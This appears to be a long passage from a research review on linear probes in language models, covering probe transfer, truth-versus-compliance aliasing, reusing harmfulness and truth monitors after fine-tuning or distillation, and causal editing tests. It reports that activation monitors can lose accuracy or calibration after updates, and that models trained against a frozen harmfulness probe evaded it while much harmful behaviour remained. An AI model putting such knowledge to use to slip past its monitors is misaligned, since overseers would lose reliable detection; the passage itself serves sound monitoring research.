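Ying and colleagues conclude that a single direction may work for two datasets even when probes transfer poorly between them. For example, the first coordinate might be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in both domain A and domain B. The second coordinate is +3 for true statements and −3 for false ones in A, but +3 or −3 at random in B. The widest-margin probe for A has weights (1, 3). In B, it scores 10 or −8 on true statements and 8 or −10 on false ones, so it is right half the time. Training on both domains finds the weights (1, 0), which classify both perfectly. Training on A alone doesn't find them because the second coordinate widens the margin there, as a confound can.

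The success of joint training is also ambiguous. Suppose a model encodes truth only in the first coordinate in one domain and only in the second in another, and the unused coordinate is always zero. A probe with weights (1, 1) then works in both domains by adding two separate detectors, although the model has no shared truth direction. With 8,192 dimensions and a handful of domains, a probe can easily combine separate detectors this way.

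To look for both general and highly specific directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states and repeated the procedure. The first direction had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 in every domain, and several later ones also worked in many domains. After removing these, they still found highly specific directions, which worked in one domain and were near chance in most others. They consider it possible that the general directions are sums of specific ones. Transfer among the five kinds of truth is stronger evidence of something shared, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind. The corresponding test for lying would train a probe on all forms of lying but one and test it on the form left out. Ying and colleagues warn that even a detector trained on broad data may miss new forms of deception.

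### When truth and compliance coincide

A truth probe can also fail on new data because its training labels fit two concepts equally well. In Jayabahu's game with a secret bit, the prescribed answer always matches the truth for allies and is always its opposite for rivals. Jayabahu calls the complete overlap of the two labels on allies perfect aliasing, and held-out tests on allies cannot reveal it. On rivals, a probe with an AUROC of a for truth has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer, so a truth score below chance does not prove that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

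Training on both ally and rival trials fixes this, because the two labels then disagree on some examples. Probes trained this way had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same rival trials, in all three training runs of the language model. They also had about twice as many examples, and the comparison doesn't show how much that contributed. A developer who has never caught a model deceiving can't train probes this way, because they won't have labelled rival trials. Aliasing makes a reversal possible but not certain. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth there.

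Removing the ambiguity didn't make the probe generalize to a harder version of the game. In the main game, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may read a copy of it. In the harder version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Frozen probes trained on both allies and rivals in the main game fell as low as 0.282 on the harder version, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

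The same ambiguity helps to interpret the results on inverted lying. For four of the five kinds of truth, the claims followed a request to state a fact, so true statements were also the compliant ones. The inverted prompt separates truth from compliance, so a probe that detected only truth would score 0 on the inverted data, and one that detected only compliance would score 1. The actual score of 0.55 suggests that the probe detects a mixture of the two, or that its direction matters little in the new setting. A probe trained on inverted lying could have learned to detect either falsehood or compliance. On the five kinds of truth, a falsehood detector would score 0 and a compliance detector would score 1, so the observed 0.28 is closer to a falsehood detector.

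### Why the findings disagree

Studies disagree partly because they tested probes under shifts of different sizes. In ProbeDrift, a method that measures how far hidden states lie from the training data scored 0.30 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.35 when the test dataset was left out of training. The method looks fully robust to that shift, the only one tested in the paper that introduced it, but it scored −0.15 when trained on a single other dataset from the same task. Still, mild shifts can account for much of the drop in performance. For the middle-layer probe on Llama's short answers, PRR is 0.31 lower when the probe is trained on a single dataset from another task than when it is trained on the same dataset, and leaving one dataset out already lowers it by 0.17.

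The size of the shift doesn't separate the papers with favourable results from the rest, though. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* lists thirteen earlier papers that tested probes on new data. In seven of them, the proposed method beat every baseline after the shift. Four of these seven had tested on other tasks, as had four of the remaining six. The choice of baselines may explain more, because four of the seven favourable papers didn't compare their method with the model's output probabilities, which turned out to be the hardest baseline to beat on short answers.

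The studies also probe different concepts. Ying and colleagues used simple, widely known claims written by others. The probes in ProbeDrift and the experiments on code predict whether the model's own output is right, and a model often errs because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Its hidden states could clearly separate "Paris is the capital of France" from "Berlin is the capital of France" and still contain little sign that one of its own answers is wrong. Good transfer on the first problem therefore doesn't contradict poor transfer on the second.

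Finally, how similar two datasets look is a poor guide to how much performance a probe will lose between them. Probes transferred less well between two collections of medical exam questions than between definitions and facts about fictional characters. One possible reason is that the same language model wrote the definitions and the fictional facts from similar instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because probes also transferred to and from ethical judgements, which came from an older dataset. The medical study also tested its probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted on an internet forum. On surface measures, these questions are less like MedQA than either of the other exam collections is. The AUROC on the forum questions was 0.695 and 0.680 for the two larger models, far better than on MedMCQA, and 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller ones.

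## Reusing the probe after the model has been retrained

Unlike a new dataset, retraining changes the model itself, so the same sentence produces different hidden states. Developers often fine-tune a base model into a chat assistant or distil it, which here means fine-tuning it on text that a stronger model wrote. Anyone with a probe for the old model then has to decide whether to reuse it on the new one.

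### Why the latent space moves

Each layer uses weight matrices to compute what it adds to the running vector, and fine-tuning changes those matrices. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning rotates the matrices' main output directions and shifts the average hidden states away from those of the base model. Penalizing the rotation reduced both effects.

Much of the change that retraining makes to a model's embeddings may be fairly simple. *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer* (O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia, 2025) fitted a linear map from a base model's embeddings to those of its fine-tuned version. On ten datasets, the base model with this map outperformed linear probes and sometimes came close to the fine-tuned model. An invertible linear map can make a frozen probe fail even though a refitted probe could still detect the concept.

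### The same 30° rotation, with and without damage

For example, a frozen probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 reads only the first coordinate. The old model puts positive examples at 2 on this coordinate and negative ones at −2. Sentence length changes only the second coordinate, by +1 or −1, so every margin is 2.

Now suppose retraining rotates the whole space by 30°. The new first coordinate is 0.87 times the old first coordinate minus 0.5 times the old second one. The positive examples score 1.23 or 2.23, the negative ones score −1.23 or −2.23, and the probe's accuracy stays at 100%.

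If sentence length instead adds +4 or −4, the old margins are still all 2, but after the same rotation the positive examples score −0.27 or 3.73, and the probe misclassifies half of all examples. The line between the class means turned by 30° in both cases. The errors come from sentence length, which used to vary at right angles to w and now varies partly along it. If retraining had turned only the concept's direction and left sentence length on the second axis, the margins would have shrunk to 1.73 and the probe would have made no mistakes.

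The angle alone therefore doesn't determine how much performance the probe loses, except in the simple case where the two classes form round clouds of equal spread and the probe points along the old difference of means. In that case, if retraining rotates the difference of means by θ, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation between the classes. A 30° rotation would leave 87% of the separation and lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90.

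### The crossed test

To find out what retraining changed in a real model, the tester fits one probe on the old model and another on the retrained model, using the same training texts and settings. The tester then scores both probes on both models with the same held-out texts.

| | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | The original performance | Whether the new probe's direction already worked before retraining |
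| New model | What a monitor left in place will do | Whether a linear probe can still read the concept |

Suppose each probe works on its own model. If each also works on the other model, the probes are interchangeable on this data. If both fail when swapped, as in the toy case with the large length effect, the concept is still readable in both models, but each model requires different probe weights.

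Sometimes only one of the two probes works on both models. If it is the old probe, this suggests that retraining introduced an extra cue that the new probe relies on. If it is the new probe, the old probe depended on something that retraining disturbed.

Disagreement between the probes points to retraining only if it exceeds that between two probes fitted on disjoint halves of a single model's data.

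### Harmfulness probes on distilled models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested three of the four cells on four base models. Each base model had two successors, one distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 800,000 samples and one that the developer had instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests). The probe classified prompts as safe or unsafe, using the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest, a test suite in which both kinds contain the same alarming words. It read the average activation over the last eight tokens, and each test used prompt types that the probe had not seen in training.

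| Base model | Old probe, old model | Distilled: rotation | Old probe | New probe | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

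Distillation rotated the safety direction by 30° to 35°, measured as the angle between the two models' differences of means, but the old probe's AUROC fell by at most 0.011. The size of the rotation showed no clear relation to the change in AUROC.

To test whether the rotation was specific to the safety direction, the experiment included 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Under distillation, most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more in every family, so the rotation was a general effect of distillation.

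In the distilled models, the old probe also kept more of the class separation than the round-cloud formula predicts. It kept 88% to 98%, with cosines of 0.82 to 0.86. This could be because part of the rotation was into directions along which the prompts hardly vary. The evidence is weak, because each share is uncertain by 11 to 19 percentage points and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent pattern.

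Even if the old probe scores as well on the successor as it did on the base model, a new probe may score higher. The successors separate the classes slightly better than the base models do, and the old probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than a new one in all eight cases. On prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, the old probe's AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053, but for two of the instruction-tuned models, a new probe would have scored about 0.06 higher.

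A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still works, either. At their default threshold, the old probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and this rose to 38% to 68% on the distilled models. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this problem directly on 16 public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts. In the worst case, the share flagged rose to 15%, although AUROC never moved by more than 0.006 in the main comparisons.

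### Updates that do break frozen probes

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Duan froze probes for four concepts on two chat models and tested them after twelve kinds of model update, defining a "big drop" as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC.

Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, caused a big drop in only 1.9% of cases, compared with 43% for LoRA fine-tuning and 54% for LoRA on top of a quantised model. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of cases, probes for harmfulness in 36%, and probes for whether a request should be refused in 8%.

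The 43% is less precise than it would be with 720 independent cases, because the 720 cases come from only six fine-tuned models, each tested with four concepts, six layers and five subsamples of the probe's training data. Still, the difference between the results for fine-tuning and quantisation is too large to dismiss. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the models.

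Harmfulness probes survived distillation but often failed after LoRA, which is usually a lighter intervention. One likely reason is that the probes read different tokens. Duan's probes read the final token of a prompt in chat format, close to where the model starts its answer, while the distillation experiment used plain text and averaged over eight tokens. The distillation experiment also used layers that worked well on the base model, whereas Duan counted every layer tested, starting with layer 4.

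*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides evidence that how well a probe transfers to a retrained model depends on the token position it reads. Laubrock trained probes on six base models to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, then moved the probes between each base model and its post-trained version. He measured the loss in d′, the distance between the class means in units of their spread. The average loss never exceeded 0.15 at the positions of the text, but in the upper third of the layers it averaged 0.7 to 1.9 at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. For example, a fall in d′ from 2.5 to 1 lowers AUROC from 0.96 to 0.76.

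Many of the text-position probes scored at ceiling, which could hide a loss. Scores on the short chat messages had more room to fall, but the largest loss there was still only 0.16. At the last position, even probes trained on the post-trained model did worse than their base-model counterparts on at least one set of texts in four of the six families. Post-training apparently made some of the information at that position harder to read, as well as moving it.

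### Thirty personas and two sets of probes

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, filled in all four cells. They wanted to know whether a model trained to play Charles Darwin starts to represent Darwin's outdated beliefs as true, and they needed to rule out that the truth probe had become unreliable after the retraining. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B separately for 30 personas and fitted a new truth probe on each fine-tuned model, using the same statements and settings as for the original probe.

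The new probes had an average cross-validated accuracy of 0.962, matching the original probe's. Their weight vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original's, an angle of roughly 14°. The table gives the average score over 14,400 statements, where a higher score means "more likely true".

| | Original probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Persona model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

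With the original probe, the average score is 0.35 lower on the persona model than on the original model. Switching to the new probe lowers the original model's average by 0.43, even though its hidden states are the same. A researcher who compared only the original model and probe with the persona model and new probe would see a fall of 0.72 and might attribute all of it to fine-tuning, when more than half comes from switching probes.

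The effect of switching probes was nearly the same on both models, differing by only 0.06. This is consistent with fine-tuning having left the truth direction mostly intact. However, the cells contain average scores rather than accuracies, so they don't show how well each probe separates true statements from false ones on the other model. For the Darwin model, the two probes ranked the statements almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

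The cosine of 0.97 is also specific to layer 30. At layer 56, the average over 15 personas was 0.82. Two other kinds of training rotated the truth direction much further at layer 56. A longer procedure that trains a character's values into the model gave a cosine of 0.40. Training on bad medical advice, which makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics as well (emergent misalignment), gave 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues contrast that 0.58 with the 0.97, which overstates the difference because the two figures come from different layers.

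### A probe written as a sum of activations

If retraining mostly rotates and stretches the latent space, a probe defined by examples instead of fixed coordinates could still work afterward. Leask and Al Moubayed developed a method that rewrites a probe direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's activations, with no loss in task performance. The resulting probes are invariant to affine changes of the space, meaning any combination of rotation, stretching and shifting.

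The toy case that fell to 50% shows why examples help. Suppose one positive and one negative text of the same length have hidden states (2, 4) and (−2, 4). Their difference is (4, 0), which points along w. After the rotation, their difference is (3.46, 2), which points along the concept's new direction. A probe defined as the first text's hidden state minus the second's therefore rotates with the space, and all four margins return to 2 without any new labels.

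Stretching needs one more step, because it also changes which directions vary most. Let t be a weighted sum of activations whose weights add up to zero, and let Σ be the covariance of the hidden states. The score

tᵀΣ⁻¹h

then stays the same, apart from a constant, after any invertible affine change. The tester recomputes t and Σ by running the same texts through the new model.

Leask and Al Moubayed conclude that simple transformations of parts of the space sometimes partly explain why a base model's probe does badly on a fine-tuned version, and that the structure of the space changes less than other methods indicate. Other changes may also contribute. If retraining moves the ten texts relative to the rest, for example, the sum no longer points along the concept, and an affine-invariant probe fails too. That failure would be more informative than a frozen probe's because it would rule out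 a change of coordinates as the only cause.

Duan's repair relies on the same idea. It runs unlabelled texts through both models and learns a map between the two sets of hidden states, so that the old probe can still be used. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but by a lenient standard that required only recovering half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that such maps preserved AUROC but often not the false-alarm rate. With one kind of map, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases.

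### When to refit, and what refitting hides

If the model has only been quantised, checking the old probe's AUROC and threshold is usually enough. After fine-tuning, the tester should also fit a new probe and switch to it if it beats the old one by more than the usual difference between refits on a single model. The tester can reuse labels that describe the text, such as whether a request is harmful, but has to collect new labels for what the model does, such as whether its answer is correct, because the new model gives different answers.

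The old probe is of little use if its score was part of the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower the score of a frozen harmfulness probe. The hidden states moved across the probe's boundary while much of the harmful behaviour remained.

The old probe is often better than a refitted one for measuring how the model has changed. Refitting sets the probe's direction, zero point and scale anew, which would hide even a complete swap of true and false statements. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) therefore fits a single truth probe on the unmodified model, applies it to every fine-tuned version and tracks how its readings drift.

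The size of a finding can depend on whether researchers use the original probe or refit it. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1, then measured how much emergent misalignment raised the scores of false claims that deny historical atrocities. In Qwen 3 8B, the rise was 0.16 with a refitted probe and 0.52 with the original. For the character training in Llama, false beliefs from the character's era gained more relative to other false claims with the refitted probe (0.20) than with the original (0.04). When the researchers kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 on the retrained model, the gain was 0.39. The original direction had captured the change, but the outdated scale had made it look much smaller.

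Refitting on several retrained models at once can also introduce a confound. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned models to keep a secret word. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, even while the models answered unrelated requests. But hidden states from each model appeared in both the probes' training and test data, so a probe could succeed by recognising the model instead of the word. Holding out whole models from the probes' training data would distinguish between these explanations.

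## Testing whether the model uses the probed concept in a downstream task

A probe can remain accurate under noise, rewording and retraining even if the model never uses the information it detects. Suppose a later layer's output of "yes" or "no" depends only on the first coordinate of a hidden state, while the second coordinate records whether the text contains a question mark. A probe can detect the question mark perfectly from the second coordinate, but changing that coordinate would never change the answer. To test whether behaviour depends on a concept, experimenters edit the hidden state while the model runs and record what happens to the output.

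### Readable but unused

Almost since they began probing language models, researchers have doubted that a probe's accuracy shows whether the model uses the probed concept. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe can score well on labels assigned to words at random. A year later, Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties even when the task doesn't require them.

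In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses properties such as part of speech when it predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear classifier for a property, projected its directions out of the hidden states, and fitted another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT's final step predict words from the altered hidden states. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

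| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

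The probe identified phrase starts with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would give, yet removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information clearly did. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and removing almost any 738 ruins word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that removal caused.

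In current models, a probe can also read a concept that the model's answers don't reflect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks a model whether one thing causes another, then repeats the question with cause and effect swapped. It reports that hidden states can encode the causal direction while the model's Yes/No answers fail to express it.

### Three edits along the probe direction

The test has four steps:

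1. Choose a task whose answer should depend on the concept, and write down in advance how the answer should change.
2. Edit the hidden state along the probe direction at one layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run on the edited state and record the output.
4. Repeat the run with random directions, using edits of the same length.

Three edits are common for the second step. In the formulas, w is the probe direction scaled to length one, μ is a reference point, usually the mean hidden state, and ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product of a and b.

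Projection: h′ = h − ⟨h − μ, w⟩w

Added shift: h′ = h + αΔw

Reflection: h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w

Projection gives every hidden state the same value along w. A shift moves every hidden state by the same amount, which depends on Δ, the average distance along w from one class to the other, and α, which sets the strength. Reflection moves each state to its mirror image on the other side of μ.

The toy probe with weights (3, 4) and constant −5 has unit direction w = (0.6, 0.8). The midpoint of the two example states, (3, 1) and (−1, 0), is μ = (1, 0.5). For the state h = (3, 1), h − μ = (2, 0.5), which has component 2·0.6 + 0.5·0.8 = 1.6 along w. Reflection subtracts 2·1.6w = 3.2w = (1.92, 2.56) from h, which gives (1.08, −1.56). The score changes from 8 to 3·1.08 − 4·1.56 − 5 = −8. The table compares the three edits, using a shift of 3.2 from the positive towards the negative class.

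| Edit | State (3, 1), score 8 | State (−1, 0), score −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | (2.04, −0.28), score 0 | (−0.04, 1.28), score 0 |
| Added shift | (1.08, −1.56), score −8 | (−2.92, −2.56), score −24 |
| Reflection | (1.08, −1.56), score −8 | (0.92, 2.56), score 8 |

The shift moves the negative state far beyond anything in the data, so it suits only examples that start in the positive class. Reflection treats both classes alike, but it depends on the mean μ. If nine in ten examples were positive, μ would lie 1.28 units on the positive side of the boundary. Reflecting (3, 1) about μ would then leave it 0.96 units on the positive side, and the probe's prediction wouldn't change. Reflecting about the midpoint between the class means avoids this problem.

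### Random directions of equal size

The fourth step is needed because almost any edit changes some answers if it is large enough. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which edits a direction that separates languages, draws random unit vectors and scales them to the length of the targeted shift. In its 2,048-dimensional latent space, these vectors are nearly at right angles to the language direction.

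Matching the size of a random control takes more care with projection. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction captures very little of h − μ, so projecting it out barely changes the hidden state. A fair control subtracts a random vector with the same length as the component that the real projection removed.

The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of N random directions do at least as well as the probe direction, the usual p-value is

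p = (k + 1)/(N + 1)

Sahoo and colleagues used this control in their study of reasoning types, where the probe had a format confound. On problems that Qwen3-14B had got wrong, they shifted its hidden states from the average for one reasoning type towards the average for another. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, so p = 6/21 = 0.286.

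They conclude that the direction has no functional link to reasoning, but the experiment was too small to support that. It used at most 15 problems, so the two percentages differ by little more than one problem. Even if the targeted shift had outperformed all 20 random directions, p would have been 1/21, or 0.048. The number of correct answers was also an odd outcome to choose, because a model could switch from deduction to abduction without getting more answers right.

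Correcting 40% of wrong answers would have looked like a success without the control, in which random shifts corrected nearly a third. In another test, Sahoo and colleagues added two shifts at once, towards different reasoning types. The output collapsed every time, as it did with every pair of random shifts.

Directions drawn uniformly at random may be too weak a control. Lee and Heimersheim's GPT-2 experiment suggests that a probe direction could outperform them simply because it lies along directions in which hidden states usually vary. Covariance-matched directions and probe directions for unrelated concepts are stricter controls.

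### Whether the direction is necessary

Shifting activations along the probe direction tests whether the change is sufficient to alter the model's behaviour, while projecting the direction out tests whether the behaviour depends on the component that is normally there. This difference matters when the probe direction is only loosely related to the direction that later layers use.

Let r be the unit direction that later layers read, and θ the angle between r and the probe direction w. A shift of length a along w changes what those layers read by a·cos θ. If θ is 84°, cos θ is about 0.1, so a shift of 30 along w has about the same effect on them as a shift of 3 along r. If w is projected out instead, a concept signal of size s along r shrinks only to s(1 − cos²θ), or about 99% of its original size. Steering along w would therefore look effective at high strength, even though the model hardly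 depends on w in ordinary runs. Projection is the better test of whether the model uses the probe direction.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma-2-9B's answers depended on a truth direction. They instructed the model to deceive and had it label factual statements "True" or "False". The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting it out at layer 20 changed 18.1% of the answers.

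They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to look for the parts of the direction responsible for this effect. Each feature contributes its own direction d, multiplied by the feature's activation f. The table shows the effect of removing 16 features chosen in different ways.

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting activation | 17.6% |
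| High in both the probe's ranking and the ranking by effect on the answer | 12.1% |
| Closest alignment with the probe direction | 6.1% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Alignment alone was a poor guide because a feature can point along w but rarely be active. Only 3 of the 16 features in the activation-based set were also in the best-aligned set.

The random features are a weak control, since most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any one input and removing them changes almost nothing. Comparing the best-aligned features with those high in both rankings accounts better for the size of what was removed. The former made up 13.9% of the hidden state's length and the latter 5.7%, yet removing the latter changed twice as many answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" after every removal, so the changes didn't come from garbled output.

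Some evidence suggests that the model lost information about truth, rather than just its tendency to answer "True". In a run on 800 statements, removing 16 features that ranked high in both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. At least 70 of the 86 statements must therefore have been true, even though most of the model's original "True" answers were about false statements. A uniform push towards "False" could produce this pattern only if the answers to true statements had already been closer to changing. This evidence comes from one layer of one model.

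### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

An edit can leave some of the concept behind or damage other information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both problems with validation probes, trained on separate data from the probes that guide the edit. Its three measures all range from 0 to 1.

Completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

P̂ is the validation probe's output for the concept after the edit, and P* is the output a perfect edit would produce. The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the edit should make a singular subject plural, P* gives "plural" probability 1. If the edit should erase the concept, P* gives all k values equal probability, and the formula multiplies δ by k/(k − 1) so that completeness can still reach 0.

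Selectivity = 1 − δ(Q̂, Q)/m

Q is the validation probe's output for a different property before the edit, Q̂ is its output for that property after the edit, and m is the largest possible distance from Q.

Reliability = 2CS/(C + S)

This is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S. Doing nothing gives perfect selectivity but little completeness, so it scores badly.

Suppose an edit raises the validation probe's probability of a plural subject to 0.9 and lowers the probability that another noun is plural from 0.8 to 0.6. Completeness is then 0.9. The distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2·0.9·0.75/1.65, or about 0.82.

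Canby and colleagues tested six editing methods on BERT, using natural sentences from Wikipedia. BERT had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where "locks" is correct because "boy" is singular. They edited the subject's grammatical number, and selectivity measured how this affected the number of the noun just before the gap, here "keys". The table gives each method's best reliability in the last layer.

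| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switches the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switches the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases the value, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
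| RLACE | Erases the value, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The nonlinear methods train a small neural network as the probe and adjust the model's representation along the probe's gradient until the probe predicts the new value. In layers 1 to 9 of BERT's 12 layers, all three nonlinear methods were more reliable than any linear method. In layers 10 to 12, AlterRep, a linear method, was the most reliable. Nonlinear edits are usually more reliable except near the output, where the model's last step has to read the information linearly. If editing a middle layer along a linear probe direction has no effect, that may just be because the edit was linear.

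More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's behaviour more. In the last layer, most AlterRep settings reduced the share of correct verb forms from 98.6% to almost zero.

The low scores for erasing are harder to interpret. INLP is the method behind amnesic probing, and AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so the directions can't explain the gap between them. As Canby and colleagues point out, no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The validation probes were therefore never trained on hidden states that lack number, and their training gives no reason to expect an output of 50% for one. The figure of 0.33 may reflect the validation probe as much as the edit. Selectivity is also limited because it covers only the properties that the tester thought to measure, and here only one was measured.

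### Difference of means and logistic regression in "quirky" models

The choice of estimator can determine whether an edit works, even though it makes little difference to accuracy on familiar data. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high if the prompt mentioned Bob.

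They reflected the hidden states along several probe directions, one layer at a time, with 300 examples per experiment, and measured how well the model's output still followed Bob's labels. Difference-of-means directions changed the output far more than those from logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that corrects for covariance.

The earlier toy case with true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0) shows how this can happen. The difference of means points along (1, 0) and the logistic direction along (1, −1). With μ at the origin, reflecting a true statement along the difference of means moves it to (−1, 0), where a false statement would be. Reflecting it along the logistic direction moves it to (0, 1). Each edit flips the sign of the corresponding probe's score, but a later layer that uses only the first coordinate gets −1 after the first edit and 0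 after the second.

Mallen and colleagues suggest that the difference of means may be more robust to new data because it has a greater influence on behaviour. Their results support this only weakly. When they moved probes from Alice's prompts to Bob's, the difference of means recovered 76% of the performance gap between the two contexts, and logistic regression recovered 81%. When they also trained the probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, the figures were 69% and 68%. The edits also had relatively little effect in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best.

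### Probe circuits and output circuits

Researchers can also trace which parts of the computation produce the probe's score, rather than edit along the probe direction. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this for two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They replaced the nonlinear parts of each model with sparse features whose influence they could follow from layer to layer. For each prompt, they built one graph of the features that feed the probe's score and another of those that feed the model's next token. They then removed either the features that appeared in only one graph or those that appeared in both. The table gives the results for Gemma.

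| Features removed | Toxicity: probe score | Toxicity: tokens changed | Truthfulness: probe score | Truthfulness: tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the probe-specific and output-specific features had clearly separate effects. Removing the probe-specific features cut the probe's score by 60% without changing any next tokens, while removing the output-specific features changed every next token but barely changed the score. The effects were less clearly separate for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe-specific features changed a quarter of the tokens, and in Llama it didn't change the probe's score at all.

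Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing output rely on separable mechanisms. But part of this separation comes from how they chose the features. Features are missing from the output's graph because the tracing method rated them unimportant for the next token, so removing them should rarely change that token. The main comparison also has no control with random features.

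Using the next token as the outcome limits the conclusion further. One example prompt quotes a toxic message from a harassment report and continues "The platform...", and the model predicts "removed". Many next tokens don't depend on toxicity, and a model could use its toxicity features a sentence later. The word "separable" also understates the role of the features in both graphs, because removing them lowered the probe's score and changed 38% to 67% of the tokens.

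### When an edit changes nothing

Addition is an unusually strict test because arithmetic determines exactly how a successful edit should change the answer. In 47 + 25, the units column carries 1 to the tens column. If an edit removes only the carry, the answer should change from 72 to 62.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that linear probes could read carries at every layer of Olmo-3-7B, but steering along the probe directions did not control the carries. Dalton then tried a method that learns which part of the hidden state to swap between two problems with opposite carries. This swap produced exactly the predicted answer in 1 of 64 held-out pairs for the model after the first stage of post-training, and in 8 of 64 for the final model. Copying the whole layer-27 hidden states of the eight tokens before the relevant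 column from one problem into another never produced the predicted answer.

The failures could mean that the model doesn't use the carries it encodes, but Dalton says they could also come from editing the wrong places, training the swap badly, or the model not adding column by column at all.

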